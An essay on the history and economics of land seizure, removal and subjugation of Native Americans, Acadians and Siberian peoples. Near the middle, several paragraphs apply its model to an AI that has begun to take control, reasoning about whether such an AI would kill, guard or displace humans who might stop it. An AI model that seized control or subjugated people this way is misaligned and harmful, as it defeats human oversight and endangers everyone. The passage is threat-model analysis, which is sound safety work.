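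The northern peoples did lose land. In 1836, they ceded an area almost 40% the size of present-day Michigan in a treaty that they believed gave them permanent reservations. According to Mackinac State Historic Parks' *How Michigan Became a State*, Congress changed the terms after the Native representatives had left Washington, so that the government could consider removing their peoples after five years. They successfully resisted removal, and in 1855 a new treaty secured their claims in the north. Estimates of how many Native people went west from Michigan range from about 650 to 1,200, out of a population of around 8,000.

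Low demand for northern land is probably only part of the explanation. British Canada was close by, and American officials worried that a war with the Great Lakes tribes might bring in the British army. Georgia's Cherokees had no such neighbour. That may be part of why Michigan's peoples did better than Georgia's, but it cannot easily explain the difference between the Potawatomi and Michigan's other peoples, because the Potawatomi could also reach Canada, and between 1,500 and 2,500 of them fled there.

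One group of Potawatomi stayed on the good land. Their leader, Leopold Pokagon, had realised in the 1820s that settlers would eventually force his people out. He sought out Catholic missionaries, and his followers became Christian farmers, which was the stated aim of federal policy. He then used treaty money to buy land from the government as an ordinary buyer. By 1838, his band owned 874 acres near Dowagiac. When General Hugh Brady arrived in 1840 to round up the remaining Potawatomi, a state judge warned that if the army took Pokagon's band, he would order it to bring them back. Brady gave the band a written exemption.

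Pokagon succeeded because he made his people harder to remove, by obtaining a legal title, a church and a judge who would take their side. The amount of land elsewhere had nothing to do with it. In the inequality *V* + *R* > *C*, he raised *R*, the loss the government would suffer by removing them, and probably also *V*, the value some powerful people placed on letting them stay.

The northern peoples were safe largely because nobody else wanted their land, and that changed when loggers moved north after the Civil War. Timber companies and speculators acquired much of the land that the 1855 treaty had set aside. In 1900, a county sheriff burned down the Ojibwe and Odawa village at Burt Lake after a timber speculator had bought the land for unpaid taxes.

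### California

In 1851 and early 1852, federal commissioners signed 18 treaties with more than 100 of California's Native nations. Under the treaties, the nations gave up about 66.5 million acres and kept 8.5 million as reservations. The land outside those reservations would have given each of the state's settlers at least 350 acres. The Senate rejected all 18 treaties and kept them secret for half a century, so the nations lost the land without getting what the commissioners had promised for it.

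Senator John Weller of California said he had voted against the treaties because the reservations included mineral land, some of it in one of the state's best mining counties. As soon as digging there paid better than digging elsewhere, he said, miners would go in, and "the whole Army of the United States could not expel the intruders".

Weller reasoned about the margin much as Ricardo did. He expected the easy gold to run out and knew that the reservations would then be the best places left, though he did not claim that miners had already run out of gold on the other 90 million acres. Promising to spare the reservations would have meant giving up little in 1852 but more every year after that, so the Senate refused. California's Native population fell from about 150,000 in the late 1840s to about 30,000 in the early 1870s, through disease, hunger and killing.

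### A people moved three times

Removal could be deadly even when a government moved people to land that its own citizens did not yet want, as it was for some of the Potawatomi who left the Great Lakes. In 1840, soldiers forced one band from southern Michigan to Kansas. The Nottawaseppi Huron Band of the Potawatomi's *1840 Forced Relocation* describes a 750-mile journey that took nearly 40 days and ended with a 100-mile walk. Several people died on the way.

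Many Americans then thought of the plains as a desert. The Cherokee Phoenix, the Cherokee Nation's newspaper, quoted an official report that called a large part of them "almost wholly unfit for cultivation". *Removal and Relocation Period (1828-1871)*, a summary by the US disaster agency FEMA, describes removal as a move from fertile soil to the semiarid centre of the country, then known as the Great American Desert. In *Andrew Jackson's Indian Policy* (1969), the historian Francis Paul Prucha rejected the story that Jackson drove the tribes into a desert that white people would never want. Supporters of the Removal Act had told Congress that the western land was very fertile.

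The supporters were right about eastern Kansas, which is excellent farmland. In 1840, though, a farmer there had no affordable way to get a crop to a large market. As von Thünen showed, even the best soil is worth nothing if it is far enough from the market. With the figures used earlier, an acre 100 miles from the market returns nothing when transport costs 0.1 a mile, but 8 a year when it costs 0.02. A railway can raise the return this much in a single season, without any improvement to the soil.

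In the late 1840s, the government moved the Potawatomi again, to a reservation 30 miles square on the Kansas River. In 1854, Congress opened Kansas to settlers. Stephen Douglas, the senator behind that law, had called for removing the "Indian barrier" to westward settlement, as Frymer recounts. An 1861 treaty broke up most of the reservation into family plots and let a railway company buy what was left over. Many families soon lost their plots to debts, taxes or fraud. Under another treaty, in 1867, they used money from their Kansas land to buy a reservation in Indian Territory, now Oklahoma. A smaller group, the Prairie Band, kept a piece of the Kansas reservation and is still there.

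Indian Territory was supposed to be permanent. People from 67 tribes eventually found homes there (Gage, *Oklahoma*, 1969). By 1879, settlers had noticed that two million acres in the middle of it belonged to no tribe, and in 1885 the Interior Department argued that it was "not beneficial to the Indians" to have so much valuable land unoccupied around them. At noon on 22 April 1889, the government let settlers race in to claim the land. Under the Dawes Act of 1887, officials were also dividing reservations into plots of 160 acres per household and opening the rest to settlers. They reached the Potawatomi reservation in 1891. Across the country, tribes lost about two-thirds of their remaining land under this policy.

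As well as land values rising, the government became much stronger than the tribes of the plains after the Civil War, as Allen and Leonard (2024) point out in *Late Homesteading*. Earlier treaties had held because both sides had more to lose than to gain by breaking them. That stopped being true for the government at about the time that railways made the land worth having, so the history of Indian Territory can't show how much of the loss was due to rising land values and how much to the government's greater strength.

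Allen and Leonard's findings suggest that land did not need to become valuable to attract settlers. They counted 1.27 million homesteads in 16 western states and found that 63% dated from after 1895, when the frontier had supposedly closed. Homesteaders had to live on a plot for years to earn it, while buyers could get public land for $1.25 an acre. Homesteaders therefore faced the least competition where land was worth less than that. Allen and Leonard argue that the government wanted people living on land whose seizure a court might later overturn. Once farms and towns were there, a tribe that won its case could get money but not the land.

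The Sioux won such a case over the Black Hills of South Dakota. An 1868 treaty had promised them the land, but prospectors found gold there in 1874, and Congress took it in 1877. In 1980, the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back.

### Plenty as an argument for taking

People who wanted Native land also appealed to abundance, but drew the opposite conclusion from it. The most influential version came from the English philosopher John Locke, who had helped administer the Carolina colony. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke held that God gave the earth to people in common, and that a man comes to own a piece of it by working it. Locke argued that fencing off a field harms nobody if it leaves "enough, and as good" for others. America was his favourite example of a place with plenty left over.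 He thought an Indian owned the deer he killed but not the forest he hunted in.

Locke's argument that a settler's fence does no harm where land is plentiful depends on the forest belonging to nobody. If it belongs to the people who hunt there, abundance means only that the settler could have gone elsewhere. Spare land makes the incumbents' loss look small, but it also makes the newcomer's need look small, and settlers generally mentioned only the first point.

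The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel turned the idea into a rule for nations. In *The Law of Nations* (1758), he argued that every people has a duty to cultivate its land, because the earth could not otherwise feed everyone. Hunters and herders who roamed over more land than they needed, he wrote, could not complain if crowded Europeans settled part of it. But he called the conquest of Mexico and Peru a plain usurpation, since people there farmed and lived in states, and he praised the New England Puritans for paying for land.

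Frelinghuysen attacked this reasoning in the Senate without naming anyone. He asked whether another man could take his hunting land because that man wanted to farm it. He accepted that a growing population might give the owners of large uncultivated regions a duty to sell, at a fair price and by consent. But he said Native nations had already done that, and had sold far more land than the country could use. The settlers therefore had no need that could justify taking the rest, even on something like Vattel's terms.

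Jackson preferred to argue that claims to land depended on using it. Prucha quotes him ridiculing Native claims to tracts where nobody had lived or built anything, "merely because they have seen them from the mountain". The Interior Department was still making much the same argument about Oklahoma in 1885.

These arguments made taking land respectable, but they poorly predict which land the government took. Under Vattel's rule, it should have taken the hunting grounds of northern Michigan early and left the Cherokees, who had ploughed fields, mills and a written constitution, on their land. But the reverse happened. The government also didn't apply the rule to settlers. Speculators bought millions of acres and left them idle until the price rose, and nobody proposed giving those acres to people who would plant them. Demand for the land explains these cases much better than the incumbents'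 failure to use it.

Removal also had causes other than demand. Prucha emphasises that Jackson, who had fought the British at New Orleans, wanted a dense white population near the Gulf coast in case a European army came back. He also thinks the federal government could not have protected the Cherokees from Georgia without a confrontation that nobody in Washington wanted. Jackson's letters support both points well, though the second overstates the government's helplessness. Prucha himself describes how Jackson, as a general in 1820, sent a small detachment to clear squatters off Cherokee land, and the men who had gathered to resist went home when the soldiers appeared. Ten years later, a state government supported the squatters, and Jackson needed that state's votes.

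Abundance may also have made removal easier by giving people who would have been ashamed to kill the Cherokees or leave them with nowhere to live an alternative they could support, which was sending them to a large and fertile country in the West. Jackson's *Message to Congress "On Indian Removal"* (1830) called the policy "not only liberal, but generous", because the government would pay for the journey and provide a new home. Some of his supporters probably sincerely wanted to treat Native people decently, though not strongly, and the spare land let them do what they thought was decent without giving up Georgia. The Removal Act promised that the United States would guarantee the new land to the tribes forever, but 59 years later the government opened part of Indian Territory to settlers in the first land run there.

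## Taking or trading: relative power and who pays for the fighting

For about fifty years after independence, the United States acquired Native land mostly by treaty. After that, it relied more and more on war. It had plenty of unsettled land in both periods, so abundance can't explain the change. The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney, in *Raid or Trade?* (1994), tried to explain it by what each side stood to lose by fighting and by bargaining.

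### When a bargain beats a fight

In their model, two groups claim the same land. Each decides whether to press its claim or drop it, and if both press, they either fight or negotiate. Fighting uses up lives and money, so if both sides expect the same result from a war, they can both do better by agreeing to something close to that result without fighting. When a war happens, something must have prevented an agreement. One side may have misjudged the other's strength, a treaty may have been hard to arrange, or the people who wanted the land may not have been the ones paying for the soldiers.

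A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose the land is worth *L* to the settlers and *B* to the incumbents. If they fight, the settlers win with probability *p*, and the war costs the settlers *F* and the incumbents *f*. By fighting, the settlers can expect to gain

*pL* − *F*,

and the incumbents can expect (1 − *p*)*B* − *f*. The incumbents will therefore sell at any price *M* above that amount. If a treaty costs *T* to arrange, settlers who pay the lowest price the incumbents will accept gain

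*L* − *M* − *T*.

The settlers choose whichever gain is larger, and leave the incumbents alone if both are negative.

In the table below, the incumbents value the plot at 100, a war costs the settlers 50 and the incumbents 10, and a treaty costs 20 to arrange. As in the earlier example of farms at different distances from a market, the plot is worth 100 to the settlers when the nearest free land is 60 miles out, and 4 when it is 12 miles out.

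| Situation | Settlers' gain from war | Settlers' gain from a treaty | What the settlers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free land at 60 miles, 50% chance of winning | 0 | 40 | Buy for 40 |
| Free land at 60 miles, 80% chance of winning | 30 | 70 | Buy for 10 |
| The same, but taxpayers cover nine-tenths of the settlers' war costs | 75 | 70 | Fight |
| Free land at 12 miles, 80% chance of winning | −47 | −26 | Leave the incumbents alone |
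| The same, but taxpayers cover all the settlers' war costs | 3 | −26 | Fight |

When the settlers become stronger, at first they still sign a treaty but pay less for the land, 10 instead of 40. They go to war when somebody else pays for most of the fighting, even though war destroys 60 in total and a treaty would have used up only 20.

In the fourth row, nearby free land protects the incumbents because it lowers the value of their plot to 4, while a war to take it would cost the settlers 50. In the last row, the settlers have just as much free land, but they fight for the plot anyway because others pay for the war, so even a small gain is enough reason to start one.

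The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* adds that treaties were easier to arrange where land claims were clear. Eastern nations mostly farmed, and their neighbours knew and respected their borders, so a buyer could tell who owned what. Plains nations followed the bison, and their claims were less clear. This may explain some of the fighting in the West, although the Cherokees lost their land despite having clear borders.

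### Treaties, battles and the army

Anderson and McChesney counted treaties and battles by decade. According to a New York Times summary quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Over the next three decades there were more battles than treaties, and the number of battles soared after the Civil War. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?* puts the turning point a little earlier, at about 1830.

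Other totals fit the same pattern. According to American Indian's *1871*, the Senate ratified about 368 treaties between 1778 and 1868, or roughly four a year. A tally reproduced by Access Genealogy lists 1,065 actions between regular troops and Native people from 1866 to 1891, or more than 40 a year.

Anderson and McChesney put much of the responsibility on the standing army, which grew during the Mexican War of the 1840s and again during the Civil War. Before then, settlers who wanted to fight usually had to do so themselves or call out a militia of neighbours who had their own farms to run. Afterwards, they could ask the federal government for professional soldiers. In a passage quoted in the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, a polemic against the federal government, Anderson and McChesney argue that such soldiers gain personally from war even when the population as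 a whole loses. Officers won promotion in the field, and generals needed a reason to keep a large force after 1865.

The counts of treaties and battles are harder to interpret than they look. Congress ended treaty-making in 1871, but officials kept negotiating agreements that Congress then passed as ordinary laws, so the absence of later treaties doesn't mean that bargaining had stopped. The treaty count also includes treaties made under duress, such as the Cherokee removal treaty, and a list of battles leaves out most killings by settlers and militias.

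The Cherokee case does support the idea that people fight more readily when others pay. Georgians got the land, and federal taxpayers paid for the removal. Rosolino Candela and Vincent Geloso, in *Trade or raid* (2020), cite an estimate that the removal cost the government about 3% of a year's national output. It happened in the 1830s, before either expansion of the army, so settlers could already shift the cost to others when the army was small.

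Governments that had to pay for frontier wars often tried to prevent them. In 1763, after an expensive war in North America, Britain forbade its colonists to settle beyond the Appalachians or to buy Native land privately. Candela and Geloso note that Canada had fewer and milder conflicts than the United States while London controlled Canadian policy towards Native peoples and supplied the troops, and that relations worsened after Canada began to govern itself in 1867. London also showed restraint because it wanted Native allies in case of another war with the Americans.

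### Jefferson's arithmetic

In November 1791, a confederacy of Native nations destroyed most of the American army's main force in what is now Ohio, killing more than 600 soldiers. Four months later, Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, wrote to David Campbell, a judge on the southwestern frontier who had been warning settlers to stay off Native land. Jefferson hoped the warnings would work. He wrote that an Indian war fought to please a few intruders would cost everyone else "a thousand times their value in taxes". He thought it would always be better to send soldiers against the intruders, which would be more just and less expensive.

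He had made a similar calculation a year earlier, in an April 1791 letter to Charles Carroll. He wanted to beat the northern nations that summer and then keep them peaceful with permanent bribes. He estimated that the money for that year's expedition would have bought generous presents for a hundred years. He also suspected that some people were using Native raids as an excuse to raise troops because they liked having troops, which is close to Anderson and McChesney's argument about professional soldiers.

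In the inequality *V* + *R* > *C*, Jefferson put *R*, the loss from removing the incumbents, at about a thousand times *C*, the cost of sparing them. That ratio gave the government good reason to leave Native nations alone whether free land was scarce or plentiful.

By 1803, Jefferson was president and thought the balance of strength had changed. In February, he told William Henry Harrison, the governor of Indiana Territory, that the government would be glad to see influential Native people run into debt at its trading posts, because they would sell land to pay what they owed. He added that the United States was now so obviously stronger that it had only to close its hand to crush them. A few months later, the Louisiana Purchase roughly doubled the area the country claimed, but he kept pressing nations east of the Mississippi to sell. He was less willing to leave Native nations where they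 were than he had been in 1792, even though the country now had more land.

### Bargains under threat

If a stronger buyer pays less, it also has a reason to weaken the seller before negotiating. *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020) criticises Anderson and McChesney for treating raiding and trading as alternatives when settlers usually did some of both. In its four-stage model, the settlers choose how much violence to use, the Native people choose how hard to resist, the settlers offer a price, and the Native people accept it or go to war.

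Violence in this model includes threats, as well as settlement that drives away game or spreads disease. The settlers use it to lower the price they will pay, so a peaceful sale at the fourth stage can follow considerable harm at the first. They use less violence when it is expensive for them and more when the other side finds it hard to resist. Allies who make resistance easier therefore reduce the violence and raise the price. Leopold Pokagon's Potawatomi had such allies in Michigan, where a judge threatened to overrule the army.

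Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo derive these results from assumptions about how each side reasons, so their model shows that coercion would have been profitable but doesn't measure how much occurred. They draw on the legal scholar Eric Kades, who argued in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* that American law and land policy helped the government get Native land as cheaply as possible, partly by preventing competition. After the Supreme Court's 1823 decision in *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, only the federal government could obtain good title from a Native nation, so a nation that disliked the government's offer had no other buyer. The Independent Institute puts the total paid for Native land by the twentieth century at about $800 million. Averaged over the contiguous United States, that is around 40 cents an acre, while the government's minimum price to settlers was $1.25 an acre for much of the nineteenth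 century.

In *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential in the 1820s*, Arthur Spirling (2014) digitized about 600 treaties and agreements from 1784 to 1911, compared their wording, and placed each one on a scale from mild to harsh according to what it demanded of the tribe. He found little sign that terms became harsher after 1871, when the president lost the power to make treaties with tribes. The main change had come about fifty years earlier, in the 1820s, and he attributes it to the growing strength of the United States.

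Terms had already become harsher a generation before the army grew, so the timing doesn't fit well with the view that the standing army ended an era of fair trade. It fits the history of alliances better. Native nations could hope for British help until the War of 1812, but mostly could not afterward. Demand for land, especially to grow cotton, was also rising in the 1820s, but that alone should have let the sellers charge more. Native nations instead got worse terms for land that was becoming more valuable, which suggests that they were losing the ability to refuse.

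Spirling's scale measures what the government demanded in writing. The government often failed to deliver what it had promised in return, so the real terms were probably worse than the written ones.

### Acadia

In the French colony of Acadia, around the Bay of Fundy in what is now Nova Scotia and New Brunswick, settlers lived in peace for over a century with the Mi'kmaq, the Native people of the area, even though they came to far outnumber them. By Candela and Geloso's figures, the settlers grew from about 500 in 1671 to 16,000 in 1755, when there were fewer than 2,500 Mi'kmaq. The Mi'kmaq knew the country better and were hard to catch, but a gap that wide would normally have led the settlers to offer lower prices and then resort to seizure.

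Candela and Geloso's explanation is that Acadia had almost no government. France neglected the colony, and Britain, which acquired it in 1713, barely governed the countryside. The settlers had almost no taxes or courts and ran their affairs through parish assemblies that usually reached near-unanimous decisions. Mi'kmaq chiefs also had to agree unanimously before going to war. A settler who wanted Mi'kmaq hunting grounds would have had to fight for them himself, after persuading nearly everyone else in the parish to accept the risk of revenge. In 1665, by contrast, the French crown sent 1,200 soldiers to Quebec, a colony of about 3,200 people. Taxpayers in France paid for their march against the Mohawks.

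They also reject two simpler explanations. The fur trade gave both peoples a reason to stay friendly, but regions with more than twenty times as much fur trade had repeated wars. Acadia was also not too poor to be worth fighting over. Its settlers had 1.59 cattle each in 1701, compared with 0.86 in Quebec in 1706.

The other explanation is that the two peoples wanted different land. The Acadians farmed salt marsh, which they drained by building earth dykes about five feet high, with sluices that let fresh water out and shut when the sea came in. The drained soil had no trees to clear and gave about 15 bushels of grain an acre, while farms in Quebec got fewer than nine. The Mi'kmaq did much of their hunting and gathering in the wooded hills and valleys, which the Acadians left to them. Because the best new land for settlers was land the Mi'kmaq used relatively little, *C* was close to zero.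 Abundance of this kind ought to protect incumbents.

Kennedy (2013) points out in *Marshland Colonization in Acadia and Poitou during the 17th Century* that Native peoples also used the marshes, and that their example probably encouraged colonists to go there for fish, waterfowl and pasture.

Candela and Geloso treat the dykes as part of their own explanation. Families would hardly have put so much work into dykes if they had expected a war, and once the dykes were built, they had more to lose by starting one. Candela and Geloso also think the Acadians gave up something valuable by staying out of the hills, because later settlers proved that the hills were good farmland. But a family with a marsh still to drain had little reason to spend years cutting down a forest. As the marshes near Port Royal, the first large settlement, filled up in the 1670s and 1680s, many younger families moved to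 new marshes further up the bay.

A case where settlers wanted their neighbours' land but had no government behind them would help separate the two explanations. California in the first year of the gold rush comes close. The Independent Institute praises its mining camps for keeping order by contract when there was hardly any government apart from a few military posts. But the contracts were between miners, and by the spring of 1849, before California had a state government to pay for militias, miners were already killing Native people in the gold country. Northern Michigan is the opposite case. The United States was strong enough to remove people there, but few settlers wanted the land, and most of the Odawa and Ojibwe stayed.

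Both comparisons support the marsh explanation, but neither is perfect. The miners were much stronger than the people they attacked, and Michigan's nations could seek help from Canada. Outside pressures also affected Acadia, where France depended on the Mi'kmaq for trade and in war and told its officials not to disturb them on land they used.

After 1755, British settlers arrived with soldiers and money from London, and they wanted Mi'kmaq village sites for shipyards, sawmills and farms. Serious clashes followed in the 1760s. Government backing and the demand for this land arrived at the same time, so either could have ended the peace. Better evidence would come from any parish that ran out of marsh before 1755. If its families moved into the hills and still got on with the Mi'kmaq, Candela and Geloso's explanation would look much stronger.

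### The deportation of the Acadians

The Acadians lost their land in 1755, when British forces deported about 7,000 of them and some 3,500 others fled. New England colonists had wanted the Acadians' farms for decades. Candela and Geloso quote a letter, printed in newspapers in three colonies, that called the expulsion a "Great and Noble Scheme" and praised the land as equal to any in the world. Although the British government paid for the expulsion, Geloso (2018), in *British Public Debt, the Acadian Expulsion and the American Revolution*, finds that the government opposed it and New Englanders wanted it.

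Land was plentiful in Nova Scotia, but most of it was forest. The Acadians had spent generations draining their fields. This made the land far more valuable than the free land around it, and so gave others a stronger reason to take it. From 1760, about 8,000 New Englanders moved to Nova Scotia, many of them to the old Acadian farms.

New Englanders had been asking for the expulsion since the 1710s, but it happened only when Britain and France were again fighting in North America, so demand for the farms doesn't explain its timing. Most Acadians had promised to stay neutral and would not swear to fight for Britain. According to Commonplace, a journal of early American history, Britain removed them because it did not trust them as subjects. The farms then stood empty for about five years, which would be odd if officials had mainly wanted them farmed. Most likely, officials acted mainly out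 of fear of the French, and New Englanders were eager to help because they hoped to get good land.

### Removing possible enemies

A power may remove people because of what they might do, even if it has no use for their land. In 1937, the Soviet government deported about 170,000 Koreans from its Far East to Central Asia, on the grounds that some of them might spy for Japan. The Soviet Union was the largest country in the world, and it had been trying for years to settle more people in the Far East.

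Jefferson's change of policy had a similar cause. He had been content to wait until Native nations were ready to sell their land. But when he wrote to Harrison in 1803, he expected France to take over Louisiana and become a rival on the Mississippi. He wanted American settlers along the river before Native nations there could find a new ally.

In cases like these, *R* is negative, because the power expects to be safer once the incumbents have gone. Let *q* be the extra chance that the power will lose everything if it leaves them in place, and let *D* be what it would lose. If *qD* is greater than *V* plus the cost of removing the incumbents, the power has a reason to remove them even when *C* is zero. More free land elsewhere does not reduce *q*, and it may increase *D*, since a power that could still gain a whole continent would lose that prospect too.

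This matters for an AI that has begun to take control but is not yet secure. Even a one-in-a-billion chance that people left free would stop it for good would matter as much to it as the resources Greenblatt estimates it would give up by sparing them. People who can shut down power stations, retake data centres or build a rival AI would pose a far larger risk. The abundance of resources in space would not protect them, because the AI would lose those resources if they stopped it.

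The usual reply is that a far stronger power doesn't need to kill people to be safe from them. It could disarm them, watch their laboratories and control the few factories that make advanced chips. If guarding people took 1% of the AI's industry at the start, and that industry doubled every year, the guarding would delay the AI by about five days. Trying to kill everyone could also be more dangerous, because people who expect to die have no reason to hold back.

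This is a good reply for an AI that is already far stronger, but an AI that has yet to secure its position may not be able to guard billions of people. Britain went through a similar change in Nova Scotia. For decades after 1713, it had only a few hundred soldiers there and settled for a promise of neutrality from the Acadians. By 1755, it could deport them but did not feel safe from France while they stayed. After France gave up nearly all its territory on the mainland in 1763, Britain let Acadians return if they swore allegiance, and it left some 70,000 French Catholics in Quebec on their farms. The Acadians were in most danger in the middle period, when Britain was strong enough to remove them but still saw them as a threat.

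The fate of people facing an AI would depend largely on how long such a period lasted and whether the AI could find safeguards it trusted. Those safeguards might leave people alive but not free. Guards and limits on technology would subjugate them, and moving them to places where the AI could watch them more easily would also displace them. The returning Acadians had to start again on other land because New Englanders were living on their farms.

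## Flight, labour and trade: what plentiful land does to the defeated

Spare land can help the victors, and it can also help the defeated by giving them somewhere to go, as it did the returning Acadians. But it can harm the defeated too. Workers are hard to find where anyone can have a farm, so a power that needs them may keep the people it has beaten.

### Somewhere to go

The anthropologist Robert Carneiro, in *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970), compared villages in the Amazon forest with villages on the coast of Peru. Amazonian villages were usually at least 10 miles apart and had all the land they could use. They often fought for revenge, prestige or the capture of women, but hardly ever for land. The winners didn't usually drive the losers out, but many losers moved deeper into the forest to avoid another attack. Because they could leave and live about as well elsewhere, nobody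 could make them pay tribute.

On the Peruvian coast, farmers lived in 78 short valleys between the mountains and the sea, each with desert on both sides. Once a valley was full, its villages began to fight over land, and the losers had nowhere to go. If the winners let them stay, the losers had to pay tribute and obey. Carneiro thought the first states grew out of such conquests. He called being hemmed in like this *circumscription*.

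His Amazonian villages support the argument from abundance better than anything in the history of the United States, since people there had plenty of land and didn't fight over it. They still fought for other reasons, but because there was spare forest, villages that lost badly were usually displaced, whereas in Peru they would have been subjugated. The losers did fairly well because the land they fled to was as good as the land they left, and nobody later tried to take it.

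Poorer land can deter flight even when people are able to reach it. Along the Amazon River, yearly floods left fertile silt, and the water was full of fish and turtles. Defeated villages could have moved inland, but life there was so much poorer that many submitted to a chief in order to stay. The more incumbents would lose by moving, the larger their location rent, and the more a ruler can take from them before they leave.

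*The Origins of States* summarises work by David Schönholzer and Pieter François, who measured this gap around the world. They compared how much food early farmers could have grown in each place with the average for the surrounding land. States were much more likely to form where the difference was large. Trade and public works were also much more likely there. Among societies that had no state, 76% of the hemmed-in ones built things like food stores and irrigation systems, against 20% of the others. In Egypt, signs of organised fighting appear only after the state does. Some people may therefore have stayed in the good valleys because of what their neighbours had built there, and not because a conqueror had trapped them.

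In *Circumscription Theory of the Origins of the State*, Zinkina, Korotayev and Andreev (2016) raise the more basic objection that Carneiro assumed every village wanted to conquer its neighbours. They checked what 166 societies had fought for.

| Levels of government above the village | Societies | Fought to subjugate people or territory | Fought for fields, pasture or hunting grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
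| None | 72 | 1% | 18% |
| One | 43 | 12% | 44% |
| Two | 22 | 41% | 36% |
| Three | 18 | 61% | 39% |
| Four | 11 | 82% | 27% |

Independent villages mostly fought for plunder. Only one of the 72 villages fought to subjugate anybody, so Zinkina and colleagues think conquest is more a result of states than a cause of them. The highlands of New Guinea had crowded farmland for thousands of years but never produced a chiefdom. The researchers also suspect that the Amazon looked empty to Carneiro because European diseases had killed so many of its people, and that valuable land rarely stays free for long.

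To subjugate people, a power needs an administration as well as an army. A village that wins a war has no officials to count the losers' harvest or bring back runaways, so it can rob them or take their fields but can't easily rule them.

An expanding power with a good enough army and administration can subjugate people even on open land. Sneath (2012), in *Population, Coercion and State Formation*, points out that the Mongols conquered many neighbouring nomads who could move whenever they liked. Stocker and Xiao (2019), in *Early State Formation*, reject Carneiro's circumscription theory entirely, partly because people have always walked over the mountains that supposedly trapped them in the Valley of Mexico. That seems too harsh, since a family can cross a mountain and still find nothing to eat on the other side. Carneiro himself had already conceded, in *The Circumscription Theory* (2012),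 that barriers speed up the growth of states but are not essential to it.

### Why free land can make people unfree

The economist Evsey Domar began *The Causes of Slavery* (1969) with a puzzle from Russia. In 1550, peasants there could leave their landlords. A hundred years later they were serfs, although Russia had since conquered huge areas of good soil along the Volga and had more land per person than ever.

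Domar argued that the new land was part of the reason. Suppose a man can grow 100 bushels a year on a free plot. Nobody can hire him for less than 100, so a landlord who hires him has nothing left over. Suppose the government then forbids the man to leave. The landlord can give him 40 bushels to live on, and even if he works badly and grows only 80, the landlord keeps 40. Russia's government needed to support a large class of cavalrymen and couldn't do it from taxes, so it gave them estates. The estates were worth little without peasants, who kept leaving for the Volga, so the government took away the peasants' right to move.

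The same arithmetic explains how serfdom can end. If the population grows until an extra worker adds only 45 bushels, a free man will work for about 45. A forced worker who produces a fifth less grows 36 and eats 40, so his owner loses 4 bushels by keeping him. Landlords can then live on rent, because land has become scarce.

Domar concluded that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but not all three. The Dutch scholar Herman Nieboer had proposed much the same idea in 1900, so economists call it the *Nieboer–Domar thesis*.

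Domar himself named the main counterexamples to the thesis. The northern United States had free land and free farmers, because no government there set out to create a class of idle landlords. After the Black Death reached England in 1348, labour became very scarce, but serfdom went on declining. Domar thought that landlords who had lost most of their workers wanted to hire workers from other estates, so they could not unite behind a ban on workers moving. He accepted that free land is neither necessary nor sufficient for slavery.

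Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky suggested in 2011 why the evidence is so mixed. When workers are scarce, a lord gains more by forcing them to work, but workers can also earn more by escaping, for example to a town. Either effect can be larger. *Was Domar Right?* (Klein and Ogilvie 2017) tested this with tax records from 11,349 villages in Bohemia in 1757, where every lord had the same legal powers and the crown forbade lords to compete for one another's serfs. Villages with more land per worker owed more forced labour. The effect was modest, and it might have been reversed in a country with stronger towns.

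Evidence from other continents is weaker. Fenske's *Does land abundance explain African institutions?* (2010) found slavery in a worldwide sample where the land was good and the population was neither very sparse nor very dense. He was more cautious in a 2012 version because soil and terrain predict both population and slavery, which makes it hard to tell whether one caused the other.

Free land therefore makes people both more valuable to a ruler and harder to hold. The Amazonian villages couldn't stop anyone from leaving, while the Russian government could. But a government that can hold people will do so only if it wants their work, and if it wants only the land, the easiest course is to push them off it.

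In the inequality *V* + *R* > *C*, *R* includes the work and trade that a power would lose by removing people. Incumbents should therefore be more likely to stay where their labour or trade is worth more to the power than their land, and where the power can't replace them cheaply. The abundance of land elsewhere matters less. Several frontiers of the last four centuries allow a rough test.

### Furs

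Russian Cossacks crossed the Urals in the 1580s and reached the Pacific in 1639. They came for sable, a fur valuable enough to carry thousands of miles. Local people knew where the sables were and how to survive the winter, so officials made each group pay a yearly tribute in furs, called *yasak*, and took hostages to enforce it. If the officials had driven the hunters away, they would have lost the tribute. Infoplease's *Siberia* notes that governors interfered little with local customs and religion, and that the furs, together with duties on Siberian goods, more than repaid the state for the conquest.

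Most Siberian peoples kept living on their land, but huge numbers of them died. W. W. Norton's *Siberia Absorbed* puts the native population at over 300,000 in 1600. By 1700 the Yakuts and the Tunguz had lost 80% of their people, mostly to new diseases, and brutal treatment made the losses worse. The Yakuts recovered, and the 1897 census counted more than 200,000 speakers of their language.

Russians soon learned to do the hunters' work themselves. Bychkov's *Russian Hunters in Eastern Siberia in the Seventeenth Century* describes professional Russian trappers who worked the same forests so efficiently that sable had nearly run out by the late 1600s. Officials then accepted less valuable furs as tribute, as Elert explains in *Yasak Tribute in Siberia in the Second Quarter of the 18th Century*, and nomads across Siberia were still paying it on the eve of the 1917 revolution (Dameshek and Dameshek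 2022). That the Russians did not push Siberia's peoples out suggests that fur was not their only protection. Few farmers wanted the northern forest, so *C* was low and even a small *R* was enough.

Further south, the land was good for wheat. Around 1900, Russian officials surveyed Kazakh pasture, declared much of it surplus to the Kazakhs' needs, and began giving it to peasants. About three million peasants crossed the Urals between 1906 and 1914, helped by the new railway. In 1916, when the government also tried to conscript Central Asians for war work, many Kazakhs and Kyrgyz rebelled, and tens of thousands died or fled to China. These events are hard to reconcile with Infoplease's claim that the Kazakhs were among the larger peoples who thrived under Russian rule.

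In 1670, the English king gave the Hudson's Bay Company trading rights over about 1.5 million square miles of what is now Canada. For its first century, the company had only a few hundred employees there, most of them at posts on the coast. Cree and other trappers brought it beaver pelts in exchange for guns, kettles and blankets. The company had no reason to remove its suppliers and far too few men to conquer them. It generally didn't want farmers either, because they would have driven off the game. The trade still did great harm through alcohol and disease, and smallpox may have killed half the people of some nations in 1781 and 1782.

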